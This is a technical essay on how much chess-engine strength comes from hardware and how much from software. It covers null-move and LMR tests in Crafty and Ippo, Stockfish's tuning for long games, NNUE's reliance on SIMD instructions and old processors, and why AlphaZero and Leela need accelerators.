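Hyatt offered to test whichever technique the others thought most important. Roberson asked for four versions of Crafty: one with both null moves and LMR, two with only one of them, and one with neither. Hyatt's cluster of computers played each version against four other engines in two runs of about 31,000 very fast games each. In July 2010 Hyatt, in *value of LMR and null-move*, reported the same experiment on a newer Crafty, again with two runs per version and 30,000 games in each. These are the gains over the version with neither technique, averaged over the two runs:

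| | Null moves alone | LMR alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty 22.9 (2008) | 78 | 80 | 122 |
| Crafty 23.3 (2010) | 130 | 185 | 247 |

Null moves and LMR together gained 36 points less than the sum of their separate gains in 2008, and 68 less in 2010. The ratings have margins of error of only 3 to 5 points, so the shortfall is real. Hyatt suggested that null moves cut off many lines before LMR can be applied to them. Each technique is worth less when the other is present, so they are partial substitutes, although Hyatt called them complementary in another forum thread, *LMR*.

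H. G. Muller, who wrote the small engine micro-Max, warned after seeing the 2008 figures that removing a technique from a finished program understates how much it would add to a program with no other techniques. The techniques that remain provide some of the same benefit. Null moves were worth 78 Elo to Crafty without LMR and only 42 with it. Muller remembered gaining about 200 to 300 Elo from null moves in micro-Max, where they were the first such technique he added.

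A technique's value also depends on the details of how it is implemented. In 2008 Crafty reduced late moves by one ply, and by 2010 it reduced almost all of them by two. That probably explains much of the increase in LMR's value. Hyatt could not explain why null moves had also become more valuable, but suspected that some other change to the search or evaluation was responsible.

Hyatt thought the 2008 results favoured hardware. The two search improvements he considered the biggest of the previous 15 years had added only about 120 Elo, while Crafty's speed had risen from 75,000 positions a second on a 1996 Pentium Pro to about 10 million on a quad-core machine. Hyatt called this a factor of about 24, but his own figures give 133, so the comparison favoured hardware even more than he realised.

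Miguel Ballicora, who wrote the engine Gaviota, objected that two techniques as they stood in 2008 could not represent everything programmers had done since 1996. He wanted to compare the old and new Crafty on equal hardware, which Hyatt later did with versions from 1995 and 2010. Ballicora's objection seems right, because the removal tests measure two techniques well but leave out all the tuning, evaluation and faster code that came with them.

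### Do the techniques need depth?

In the same thread, Dailey and Blass disagreed about how much these techniques would have helped on an old computer. Dailey thought they would have done little, because null moves and LMR need some depth before they really help. He said a programmer who went back in time with modern knowledge might write a better program, but the improvement would not be much more than a couple of years of faster computers would have provided anyway. Blass replied that both techniques work at all time controls. He was sure they would have worked on ancient hardware, at least in tournament games with two hours for 40 moves.

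Dailey suspected that many improvements had been ineffective until hardware improved, and asked whether hardware or software should get the credit for them. Ballicora answered "Neither!" and called the gain a "synergistic effect". Hyatt put such improvements in a third category, software features that better hardware had made possible. This is close to the category Christiano proposed in 2021, except that Hyatt still regarded the gain as a direct result of hardware.

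Blass made two remarks, years apart, about how the benefit of null moves depends on search depth. An engine that can search only one ply never uses a null move, so the technique adds nothing. In *Disabling Null Move Pruning in Stockfish*, Blass argued that with infinite time an engine without null moves would do better, because both versions would search to the end of the game and only the one with null moves could misjudge a zugzwang. So the gain starts at zero, rises with depth, and eventually disappears. Where real computers have been on that curve is an open question.

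In the 2010 thread, Milos Stanisavljevic reported tests of Ippo, a strong free engine of the time, at four time controls. He played the normal version against one without null moves or LMR.

| Time control | Gain from null moves and LMR together |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds + 0.1 | 130 Elo |
| 15 seconds + 0.25 | 146 Elo |
| 1 minute + 1 second | 200 Elo |
| 4 minutes + 4 seconds | 242 Elo |

Each figure comes from 2,000 games, with a margin of error of about 10 Elo, except the last, for which only 500 games had finished. Hyatt objected that a match between two versions of one engine exaggerates the difference between them. That could inflate all four figures, but it does not explain why the last is nearly twice the first. Diminishing returns would have made the last figure smaller than the first. Dailey was therefore right that the two techniques together help more at greater depth.

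Blass was also right, because 130 Elo is a large gain for the fastest games in the table. Those games give each side about a quarter of a second per move if they last 40 moves. If Ippo searched a million positions a second, as Crafty did on one core in 2008, it searched about 250,000 per move. Crafty on a 1995 Pentium, at 30,000 positions a second, would have needed about eight seconds to search that many, and it had three minutes per move in a tournament game. Hyatt's Cray Blitz searched roughly 1,000 positions a second in 1980, so it could have searched 180,000 in three minutes.

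This rough calculation suggests that the two techniques would have been worth 100 Elo or more on an ordinary PC in 1995, and perhaps on a supercomputer in 1980. They would have been useless to Hyatt's first program, which searched about one position a second in 1970. The calculation ignores memory, which was probably the tighter limit on the old PC, and Ippo had other refinements that help null moves and LMR work safely. Even so, Dailey's estimate of a couple of years looks too short.

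Null moves on their own seem to depend less on large amounts of computation. In earlier tests by Hyatt, their benefit to Crafty fell as depth increased, although he gave no figures. He later tested their effect where much of the search remained by switching them off in Crafty 24.0 wherever at least 15 plies were left, and in another version wherever at least 20 were. Each version played 30,080 games at 5 minutes plus 5 seconds. The normal program was rated 2,641, the version with the 20-ply limit 2,638, and the version with the 15-ply limit 2,632, each with a margin of error of 3 points.

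Null moves still helped with 15 or more plies remaining, but only by about 9 Elo, so most of their value came from shallower searches, which supports Blass's view. Hyatt expected the limits to weaken play more in longer games, and said the loss would not have shown up at all in games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move.

The evidence conflicts on whether LMR alone helps more at longer time controls. Hyatt tested Stockfish 1.8 with and without LMR against the same opponents. LMR added 44 Elo at 1 minute plus 1 second (about 20,500 games per version) and 60 Elo at 10 minutes plus 10 seconds (about 2,780 games per version). The ratings in the longer test have error margins of 10 or 11 points, so the larger gain could be due to chance, and Hyatt concluded that the time control made no real difference.

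Schröder disagreed. In a 100-game match at 5 minutes per game on four cores, which he counted as about 15 minutes on one core, the version with LMR won 37 games, drew 56 and lost 7, a lead of about 108 Elo with a margin of roughly 45 either way. However, a contributor called nepossiver measured 84 Elo with ten-second games on an old 1.73 GHz laptop. That was larger than either of Hyatt's figures, though it should have been the smallest of all if LMR needed deep searches.

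The testers used different opponents, openings and numbers of cores, and Hyatt complained that the results contained ["way more noise than signal"]. His own pair of tests is the best guide because only the time control changed between them. Their results are consistent with the technique benefiting modestly from depth, but not with its failing at shallow depth. On LMR, as on null moves, the measurements are closer to Blass's view than to Dailey's.

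VandeVondele (2018) reported the effect of disabling each part of Stockfish's search in turn, with 60,000 short games per test, in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, the notes to one development version of the engine. Disabling singular extensions lowered Stockfish's rating by about 60 Elo, while disabling razoring, which abandons a search early when the evaluation is very low, lowered it by 2.

VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, then measured singular extensions and early futility pruning at several time controls. Early futility pruning stops searching a position when its evaluation is so far above the required score that the remaining plies are unlikely to matter. Its gain depended strongly on the time control, unlike the gain from singular extensions, which was the opposite of what VandeVondele had expected.

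Even so, singular extensions fail the test for a clean split in terms of computation, because a constant Elo gain is worth a larger multiple of computation as the budget grows, as in Steiner's formula.

These figures also go out of date. The measured value of futility pruning rose from about 30 Elo to about 50 in a year and a half, although only its margins had changed. VandeVondele attributed the rise to changes elsewhere in the search. The developers used to keep such values in comments next to the code, but FauziAkram (2025) removed them as completely outdated (*Dev Builds » 20250125-1929*).

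The hash table fits Ballicora's description best. Dailey thought hash tables became possible only once computers had enough memory for them, but Hyatt had used them since the mid-1970s. A small table can help a slow program, but in Stockfish's tests the disadvantage of having only a small table doubled when the engine had four times as long to search.

### Changes that help only in long games

To deal with this problem, Stockfish's developers now usually test a proposed change first at 10+0.1 and then at 60+0.6. Each match continues until its results are about 19 times as likely under one assumption, such as a small gain, as under another, such as no gain. Short games take less computing time, but they can mislead. In the *LMR* thread, Daniel Shawul had already objected to short time controls because he thought that even the weirdest reductions go unpunished in them.

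Developers sometimes adopt changes that fail tests in short games. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656*, describes new search settings that made futility pruning and extensions more aggressive. The new version failed its test in short games, winning 27,616 and losing 27,719 of 108,320. Monroe described the change as neutral in short games and increasingly beneficial at longer time controls.

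Chaly (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250112-2025*, made the engine use internal iterative reductions less often. These reductions make it search a position less deeply when the hash table has no best move for that position. He accepted a loss of 2.93 Elo (±1.6) in 50,000 short games in exchange for a gain in longer ones.

*Dev Builds » 20240121-1149* (Muzhen Gaming, 2024) gives the most complete set of figures, for search settings tuned over 152,000 games at 180+1.8. In short games, the new settings made no measurable difference (−0.5 ± 2 Elo). At a very long time control, they gained about 1.2 Elo, with 29,244 wins and 28,848 losses in 117,338 games. At a still longer one, they gained about 3.5 Elo, with 7,239 wins and 6,957 losses in 28,164 games. Matches that stop as soon as a change passes tend to overstate its gain, so these two gains are probably a little high.

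A change can also do well in short games but worse in longer ones. In May 2025, Chaly (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250513-1832*, reversed a change that had passed its tests but did not seem to scale to longer games, calling this "another scaling revert". On 16 August, Geschwentner (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250816-0951*, made the size of many reductions depend on the logarithm of the search depth, with values chosen in short games. Eight days later, after Stockfish had lost strength in a test at a very long time control, Geschwentner (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250824-1730*, removed the new terms.

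The developers mark the settings most prone to this in the source code. They warn in a comment that the effects of these settings do not scale linearly and that they have optimised them for time controls of 180+1.8 and longer. For one adjustment to LMR, they note that a small or even negative value works better in short games, while a large value works better in long games. More frequent futility pruning generally scales well with both time and threads.

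VandeVondele found that the total value of singular extensions barely changed with the time control, but their best settings can still differ. Narrower margins, which make the engine extend more often, work better in long games. Next Chess Move's *VVLTC search tune* describes an earlier set of changes for very long games that lowered the threshold for a three-ply extension from 200 to 78.

This tuning for long games has continued in 2026. *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (FauziAkram, 2026) reported new settings that gained about 4 Elo over 21,424 very long games. *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (FauziAkram, 2026) reported another set that gained about 1.4 Elo over 78,172 such games.

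Each of these effects is tiny next to the 130 to 242 Elo that null moves and LMR added to Ippo. They also involve settings, which a programmer could easily readjust for a slower machine. But they all adapt Stockfish to larger computing budgets, and the tests span a much narrower range of speeds than the history of chess computers does. The time controls, from 10+0.1 to 180+1.8, differ by a factor of 18, whereas Crafty's speed rose by a factor of 133 between 1996 and 2008 alone. An unmodified modern engine on a 1990s computer would use settings that its developers chose for far larger computing budgets than that machine could provide.

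The same trade-off affects the evaluation. In August 2026 the developers adopted a neural network that was slightly slower than the previous one. According to tony (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*, its better evaluation outweighed the lost speed at very long time controls.

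## Neural evaluation on ordinary processors

The time an evaluation takes depends on both the processor and the program. A compiler translates an engine's source code into instructions for a particular chip. If the chip has no single instruction for a job, the compiler must use several. Neural evaluation is the most important case in chess, but a much smaller one shows the effect more simply.

### Counting bits

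An engine that stores the board as 64-bit numbers can represent the squares a bishop attacks as one number, with a 1 for each attacked square. Counting the 1s, which programmers call a population count, shows how active the bishop is.

Godbolt (2025), in *Pop goes the...population count?*, counts the 1s in a binary number with a short C loop that clears the lowest 1 until none are left. For a generic processor of about 2004, the compiler produces four instructions that repeat for every 1. A bishop on an open board can attack 13 squares, so counting them takes 52 instructions. When Godbolt targets a chip from 2010, the compiler replaces the whole loop with one instruction, popcnt. Intel's Nehalem processors introduced this instruction for 64-bit PCs in 2008, according to *Faster Population Counts Using AVX2 Instructions* (2016).

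An engine does many other things, so the overall effect is much smaller. In *Dev Builds » 20200627-0819*, Fiekas (2020) made Stockfish use the equivalent instruction on an ARM server chip, and the engine ran about 9% faster. Romang (2014) got a 3% speedup from an instruction on Intel's Haswell chips that helps find the moves of rooks, bishops and queens. By a rule of thumb in *Useful data*, a 3% speedup is worth about 6 Elo at 10+0.1.

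The 64-bit board itself had a larger effect. Tord Romstad wrote Glaurung, the program from which Stockfish descends. In the forum thread *Speedup with bitboards on 64-bit CPUs*, he and Isenberg discussed his finding that such boards ran 20 to 30% slower than his older design on a 32-bit processor. A 64-bit version gained about 30%, which made the two designs roughly equal. Of Roberson's two engines, the one with 64-bit boards searched about half as many positions per second as the other in 32-bit mode, but 20% more once he had compiled it for 64 bits. He had also changed the operating system, and a newer compiler alone had made the engine 33% faster in 32-bit mode, so 64-bit processing doesn't explain the whole change.

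Programmers had argued for years about how much 64-bit words helped chess engines. In an exchange with Hyatt (2002, *Re: 64 bits*), Eugene Nalimov suspected that they made Crafty only about 10% faster, and that the new 64-bit chips ran Crafty well because they ran everything well. Kerrigan (2002, *64 bits*) pointed to published benchmarks in which Intel's 64-bit Itanium had no special advantage on Crafty.

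### What NNUE calculates

Until 2020, Stockfish's evaluation consisted of rules written and tuned by hand, now usually called the classical evaluation. NNUE replaces them with a small neural network. Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess, and Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish in 2019.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Stockfish NNUE*, the original network's inputs are yes-or-no facts such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". Combining 64 king squares, 10 kinds of other piece and 64 squares for each of those pieces gives 40,960 inputs. Another 64 are left over from shogi, for a total of 41,024. The network uses two such lists, one for each king. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains that both lists use coordinates relative to the player, so the same network works for White and Black.

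Almost all the inputs are off. A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 inputs in each list are on. Each input has 256 weights, one for each of 256 totals. The engine computes each total by adding the matching weights of the inputs that are on to a fixed starting value. It does this separately for each king, and the resulting 512 numbers are the accumulator.

Building the accumulator from scratch takes up to 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360 additions. After most moves, the engine can update it instead. If a knight moves without capturing, one input in each list turns off and another turns on. For each king, the engine subtracts one set of 256 weights and adds another, which takes 1,024 operations in total. A capture takes 1,536. If a king moves, every input in that king's list changes, and the engine has to rebuild that half of the accumulator.

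According to *Useful data*, switching off these updates in a 2023 version of Stockfish cut its speed by 46% and its rating by about 68 Elo at a time control of 60+0.6.

The remaining layers are small, but the engine has to recalculate them for every evaluation. They reduce the 512 numbers to 32, then to another 32, then to a single score, which takes 16,384 + 1,024 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications. The accumulator uses 16-bit integers and the later layers mostly multiply 8-bit ones. Small integers are less precise, but a processor can handle more of them at a time.

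### Adding many numbers at once

SIMD instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. How many depends on the width of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on. MMX, which Intel introduced in 1997 mainly for sound and video, has 64-bit registers and can add four 16-bit numbers with one instruction. Later instruction sets have wider registers:

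| Instructions | On Intel processors since | Additions needed for 256 values | Operations for a quiet knight move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value at a time | – | 256 | 1,024 |
| MMX | 1997 | 64 | 256 |
| SSE2 | 2000 | 32 | 128 |
| AVX2 | 2013 | 16 | 64 |
| AVX-512 | 2017 | 8 | 32 |

The engine as a whole doesn't speed up by these factors, because it still has to fetch the weights from memory and carry out the search. mstembera (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200813-0539*, measured Stockfish on one Intel server processor, using builds for different instruction sets:

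| Build | Classical evaluation (nodes per second) | NNUE (nodes per second) | NNUE speed relative to classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSE4.1 (128-bit registers) | 2,185,001 | 1,352,469 | 62% |
| AVX2 | 2,194,006 | 1,611,263 | 73% |
| AVX-512 | 2,216,789 | 1,671,734 | 75% |
| AVX-512 with VNNI | 2,207,232 | 1,725,987 | 78% |

VNNI is a set of instructions, designed for neural networks, that multiply 8-bit integers and add up the results. The classical evaluation's speed differed by at most 1.5% between builds, while NNUE ran 28% faster in the last row than in the first.

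*Useful data* reports that 20% more thinking time was worth 32 to 38 Elo to Stockfish 12 in very fast games, so a 28% speedup was probably worth 40 to 50. NNUE's lead over the classical evaluation would have been smaller by about that much without the chip's wider registers. This is an interaction in the four-rating table's terms, and diminishing returns cannot explain it, because both evaluations ran on the same chip and only NNUE benefited.

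The widest registers are not always the best choice. Intel chips of that period lowered their clock speed when running AVX-512 code. For this reason, mstembera (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200824-1003*, recommended 256-bit instructions for running the engine on many threads, but found that results differed on a single thread.

Without suitable code, NNUE may not be worth using. Daniele, in *Introducing Luna*, reported that a neural evaluation slowed a hobby engine so much that the engine seemed to become weaker. A later version of the code uses AVX2 and is eight times faster.

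### The tests of August 2020

The Stockfish developers announced on 6 August 2020 that they had adopted NNUE, and published results from two matches against the classical evaluation. NNUE gained 92.8 Elo (±2.1) in 60,000 games at 10+0.1 on one thread, and 89.5 Elo (±2.0) in 40,000 games at 20+0.2 on eight threads. The engines had up to 16 times as much computation in the second match, but NNUE's lead hardly shrank. As with singular extensions, this steady lead suggests that NNUE was equivalent to a larger multiple of computation in the second match than in the first.

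According to the announcement, the gain "depends somewhat on the hardware". These tests run on volunteers' computers, so both figures are averages over whatever processors the volunteers had.

NNUE achieved this lead while searching about half as many positions per second as the classical evaluation. Lichess, a free chess site that uses volunteers' computers to analyse games, compared the two on middle-aged processors with SSE4.1. It found that searching 2,250,000 nodes with NNUE took as long as searching 4,000,000 with the classical evaluation, a ratio of 56%. The NNUE search plays better even though it covers fewer nodes.

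NNUE would have lost its lead over the classical evaluation if it had run at less than about 30% of the classical speed. This estimate comes from older Stockfish tests at 10+0.1, in which eight times as much thinking time was worth about 393 Elo, or 131 per doubling. If halving the speed loses 131 Elo and NNUE still came out 93 ahead, its evaluation was worth roughly 220 Elo at equal numbers of nodes. The estimate is rough because the value of a doubling changes with the time budget, but it explains why the instruction set matters so much. NNUE would be a large improvement on a processor where it ran at 60% of the classical speed, but a slight setback on one where it ran at 25%.

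The developers soon found a way to spend less time on NNUE evaluation. MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, used NNUE only when the two sides had fairly equal material, because the classical evaluation was faster on most hardware and accurate enough in lopsided positions. The modified engine won its short match by 560 games to 400 and its longer one by 287 to 183. The software sets how often the engine uses NNUE, but the best setting depends on how slowly NNUE runs on the machine.

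On Lichess, the same computer could use different evaluations for different purposes. Volunteers' machines, including those with old processors, ran NNUE. In the browser, Lichess kept the classical evaluation because browser code had no access to vector (SIMD) instructions and the neural version was "inexplicably slow". The developers thought a bug might be part of the cause. Experimental SIMD support helped, but not enough.

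The advantage was hard to see on very fast hardware. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* describes a 600-game tournament on a machine where Stockfish with NNUE searched more than 50 million positions a second. The NNUE version scored 50%, and Stockfish 11 finished only slightly lower, with three more losses than wins. This is weak evidence that NNUE helped less on fast hardware, because the tournament was far smaller than the developers' matches and strong engines on fast machines draw most of their games.

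### NNUE on a Pentium III

NNUE's performance on the Pentium III suggests that it does not depend on modern processors. Next Chess Move's *Provide vectorized NNUE code for SSE2 and MMX targets* records a 2020 patch that added code for processors going back to the Pentium MMX. On a 1.13 GHz Pentium III, a chip from around 2000, the MMX code raised Stockfish's speed with NNUE from 38,951 to 80,586 nodes per second. With the patch, NNUE slowed Stockfish by about the same proportion on old processors as on modern ones.

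Users then reported that NNUE was stronger on the old chip too. In the June 2021 thread *Stockfish with new NNUE architecture and bigger net released* (Smith, kek w and colleagues, 2021), kek w wrote that someone had tested a Pentium III and found the classical evaluation much weaker. Henk Drost added that NNUE won there "quite easily". Neither gave a match score, a time control or a number of games, so the size of the lead is unknown. But a lead of 90 Elo or more would be hard to miss even in a short match, and the speed measurements make the reports believable.

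These reports rule out the strongest version of the hardware explanation, that NNUE became useful only when processors acquired AVX2. They don't show that the instruction set is unimportant, because the Pentium III also has SIMD instructions. If NNUE ran at 50 to 60% of the classical speed after the patch, it had run at only 24 to 29% before, which is close to but below the estimated break-even point of 30%. So NNUE may have been worth using on that machine only because of the patch.

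The patch made the program twice as fast on the same computer, so judged by when the gain appeared, it was software progress. Hyatt's rule credits hardware with changes made purely to exploit new hardware, but it doesn't clearly apply here because the MMX instructions were 23 years old. Yet the gain needed those instructions as well as the new code, which would have done nothing for a Pentium 75 because that processor has no MMX.

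The patch also changed the apparent gain from newer hardware. Its author tested a modern processor with a build limited to SSE2, and the patch raised its speed from 882,584 to 1,203,945 nodes per second. The modern processor had been about 23 times as fast as the Pentium III, but with the patch it was only 15 times as fast. Anyone dividing the progress between hardware and software would have had to reduce the hardware factor by about a third because of a change in the software.

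Programmers continued to improve the code for old chips. In *Dev Builds » 20210519-1734*, Linithien (2021) used MMX in another part of the evaluation and raised the speed on a Pentium III by 1.4%. In the June 2021 thread, however, a user called AlexChess said that an earlier network gave better results than the new, larger ones on a slow system without AVX2.

### Could NNUE have run in the 1990s?

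In October 2020, contributors to the TalkChess thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (Zenmastur and Lejeune, 2020) discussed running Stockfish on PCs from the early and mid-1990s. Vincent Lejeune estimated that Stockfish 11, which had no neural network, would search about 6,000 positions a second on a Pentium 75 and play at 2,900 to 2,950 Elo. He put Stockfish 12, with NNUE, about 50 points higher. He presumably took that lead from modern processors, and there is little reason to expect it on a chip that has to add the network's weights one at a time.

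Memory was the more basic problem. The first network's input layer had 256 × 41,024 weights, or about 10.5 million, which take up 21 megabytes at two bytes each. One contributor doubted that the file would fit on the hard disk of a 486, the processor generation before the Pentium. Lejeune replied that his own 486 had a 120-megabyte disk, but that such machines typically had only 4 to 8 megabytes of RAM. Zenmastur, who remembered having perhaps 64 megabytes in a workstation of the time, thought an unusually well-equipped computer could have met the requirements.

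Nickolas Reynolds suggested shrinking the network to fit the machine, and suspected that this would have been the best approach in any era. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, later halved the input layer by mirroring the board so that the king is always on the same side. With that change and 64 weights per input instead of 256, the original input layer would need about 2.6 megabytes and could fit in an ordinary 486's memory. Nobody in the thread had built such a network, so its strength is unknown.

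Neural evaluation seems much less realistic on the dedicated chess computers of the 1980s. Milos Stanisavljevic argued that Stockfish with NNUE plays at about 2,400 Elo when it searches only 500 to 1,000 positions, at least 500 points above the best of those machines. Others pointed out that the machines' 6502 processor has no multiplication instruction and can directly address only 64 kilobytes, less than 1/300 of the network's size. One contributor proposed reading the weights from a hard disk, which would have made each move very slow.

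A good home computer from 1997, however, could probably have run the 2020 network. A 300 MHz Pentium II from that year has MMX and, if speed is proportional to clock rate, would have run the patched Stockfish at about 21,000 positions a second, given enough memory. Lejeune cited a rating of about 3,035 for a version close to Stockfish 11 at roughly that speed. The computer's owner would have needed someone to supply the weights, and training them took far more computing than playing with them.

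This makes NNUE look more like a late invention than a product of new processors. But the networks that succeeded the 2020 one are harder to fit into an old machine.

### Wider networks

A wider accumulator can hold more information about the position but takes longer to update. Stockfish's developers widened it three times in 2023, and each time they compared the new network with the old one both at 25,000 nodes per move and in timed games. *Dev Builds » 20230531-0651* (Xu, 2023) reports the first increase, *Update NNUE architecture to SFNNv7 with larger L1 size of 2048* (Next Chess Move) the second, and *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726* (Next Chess Move, 2023) the third.

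| Values per king | Loss of speed | Elo gain at equal nodes | 10+0.1, one thread | 180+1.8, one thread | 60+0.6, eight threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 to 1,536 | not given | 27 | failed | passed | passed |
| 1,536 to 2,048 | 7.0% | 21 | failed | passed | passed |
| 2,048 to 2,560 | 12.5% | 16 | failed | failed | passed |

All three networks evaluated positions better but made Stockfish weaker in short games. The last increase in network size did not help even at 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move on one thread, where the new version won 16,224 games and lost 16,374. It passed testing only on eight threads, where the new version won 35,764 games and lost 35,276 in the larger of two matches.

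Diminishing returns explain much of the pattern. *Useful data* gives a rule of thumb that a 1% change in speed is worth 2.1 Elo at 10+0.1 but only 1.4 at 60+0.6. A 12.5% slowdown would lose about 26 Elo in short games and 18 in longer ones, while the network gains 16 at equal nodes. The rule is meant for smaller changes, so these numbers are approximate, but they show how the same network can weaken an engine at one time control and strengthen it at another.

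The wider network is equivalent to a slower computer below some compute budget and to a faster one above it. Its compute-equivalent gain therefore rises from below 1 to above 1 as the budget grows, so whether the change counts as progress depends on the machine and the time control. This makes it harder to separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones than if only the size of the gain varied.

Faster chips and better code have kept the larger networks fast enough to be practical. The last version with only the classical evaluation searched 2.30 million positions a second on an AMD Ryzen 9 3950X. A version from August 2023 searched 1.29 million on the same model of processor, or 56% as many, although its accumulator was at least six times as wide as the first accumulator. The tests used different positions, so the percentage is approximate. That month the developers removed the classical evaluation,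 which by then was about 250 Elo weaker, according to project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

The accumulator later grew to 3,072 values per king, while the layers after it stayed small, at 15 and 32 values, according to the Stockfish source file *nnue architecture*. Adding one set of 3,072 weights takes 768 instructions with MMX, 192 with AVX2 and 96 with AVX-512. A Pentium III would therefore need twelve times as many instructions as it needed for the original 256 weights, while an AVX-512 processor needs only 1.5 times that original number.

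Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the classical evaluation, added a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided. The release also included new builds for AVX-512, VNNI and recent ARM chips. The small network served much the same purpose as MJZ1977's rule of 2020, and the developers removed it in May 2026. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) records that the change made the engine about 2.5% slower and failed a test in short games. The developers accepted the loss partly because two kinds of network required more code maintenance and more training.

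Some improvements to the network help at every time control tested. In November 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (sscg13, 2025) reported a new kind of input that encodes which pieces attack which others. It passed its tests in short, long and very long games, and gained about 14 Elo at the long time control on ARM processors, though the gain may still vary with the time allowed. Three months later, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (sscg13, 2026) reported the removal of the inputs for attacks on kings, which saved 13 megabytes, more than the entire memory of the 486 PCs that Lejeune described.

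Memory also matters when a machine runs several copies of Stockfish. Each copy used to keep its own weights, but Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251102-1504* (2025) describes a change that lets them share one set. The change gained 4.7 Elo (±1.4) in 60,000 short games on volunteers' computers but barely changed the speed of a single copy, so the gain depends on what else the machine is doing.

Testers can separate the quality of an evaluation from its speed by limiting the nodes an engine searches instead of its time. In short games with a normal clock, the slower network of August 2026 won 97,403 and lost 98,082, but tony reports that it won 6,130 and lost 5,891 in a test that limited nodes. The new network evaluated positions well enough, but more of its intermediate values were nonzero, so the processor could skip less of the arithmetic.

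Stockfish 19, the current release, uses a later network design and gains up to 44 Elo over version 18. The Stockfish developers say users no longer have to choose a build for their processor, because the program detects the available instructions and runs the best code for them. A single program now contains different code for different chips. The release also supports web browsers directly.

### A chess engine as a measure of hardware

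Measuring hardware separately with a standard benchmark may not avoid these problems, because the benchmarks contain chess engines too. SPEC CPU2000, a set of programs for comparing processors, included Crafty, which SPEC's *186.crafty* describes as designed around a 64-bit word. Kerrigan cited its results in the 2002 argument about 64-bit chips. SPEC CPU 2026 includes a version of Stockfish 15.

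That version of Stockfish has both classical and NNUE evaluation. The main benchmark analyses six positions with the classical evaluation, then the same six and five more with NNUE, all to a depth of 26 plies on one thread. SPEC gave NNUE the additional positions because it was faster when the benchmark was being developed. The 2020 tests, which seem to contradict this, counted positions per second, while SPEC measures the time to reach a fixed depth. NNUE may have needed to search fewer positions to reach that depth.

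To make the benchmark fair to different processors, SPEC removed or disabled code written for particular chips and replaced some of it with portable C++. The compiler then has to generate the vector instructions itself, as Godbolt's compiler did with popcnt. The benchmark therefore measures the processor and the compiler together, on a program without the hand-written SIMD code that Stockfish's users run. Testers can also read the times for the classical and neural workloads separately, and the speed ratio between an old processor and a new one may differ between the two.

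## Engines that need accelerators, and the computing spent before the game

An old PC can run Stockfish's small network, if slowly. Other engines use networks too large to run well even on a modern processor, so they depend on accelerators, chips that do many arithmetic operations in parallel. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for neural networks. AlphaZero, which Google's sister company DeepMind announced in December 2017, ran on TPUs and beat Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that volunteers modeled on AlphaZero, runs mainly on GPUs.

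### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for every move and a value, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combined this network with Monte Carlo tree search. The engine builds a tree of positions by repeating these steps:

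1. Start at the current position and follow moves through the tree, picking the move with the highest score at each position.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, run the network on it.
3. Add the position to the tree, along with the network's probabilities for its moves.
4. Go back up the path and include the new value in the average for each move on it.

When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move it has visited most often. The score in step 1 is

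Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability from the network, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a setting.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the engine has made 100 visits. Move A has an average value of 0.20, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29. Move B has an average of only 0.05 and a probability of 0.1, but it has had just 4 visits, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 and the engine tries it next. If B's average stays the same, two more visits bring its score below A's, and the engine returns to A.

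A move with a low probability and poor results gets very few visits. This is selective search of the kind Shannon preferred, but with a network selecting the moves. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, and Stockfish searched about 70 million.

Monte Carlo tree search also averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. In alpha-beta search, a single badly misjudged position can determine the choice of move, because minimax passes extreme scores up the tree. Silver and colleagues suggested that this difference was why AlphaZero could use a large network, when earlier attempts to combine neural networks with alpha-beta had failed to keep up with faster handwritten evaluations. NNUE later showed that alpha-beta also works well with a neural network if the network is fast enough.

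### Why a large network needs an accelerator

For several years Leela's standard network had 20 blocks of 256 channels. Each block has two layers, and each layer applies 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights at all 64 squares. The whole network needs about 1.5 billion multiplications per position, over 80,000 times as many as the 2020 NNUE network. Leela must repeat all of this after every move because it can't update the previous result as NNUE does.

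A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, but evaluating a single position does not keep them busy. Much of the time is spent fetching the network's weights from memory and passing work between the processor and the GPU. If the engine sends several hundred positions together, the GPU can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. The Leela project's record of Lc0's tournament settings lists batches of 896 positions on four GPUs in 2021 and 160 on two newer ones in 2024. An ordinary processor gains much less from batching because it has too few arithmetic units to work on hundreds of positions at once.

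To fill a batch, the engine must choose many positions before evaluating any of them. This works fairly well in Monte Carlo tree search, where one more result usually changes an average only slightly, but not in alpha-beta search, where the score of one move decides whether the next is worth searching at all. Another reason to keep NNUE on the CPU is that its network is so small that sending a position to the GPU would take longer than evaluating it, according to the_real_greco's *Evolution of a Chess Fish*.

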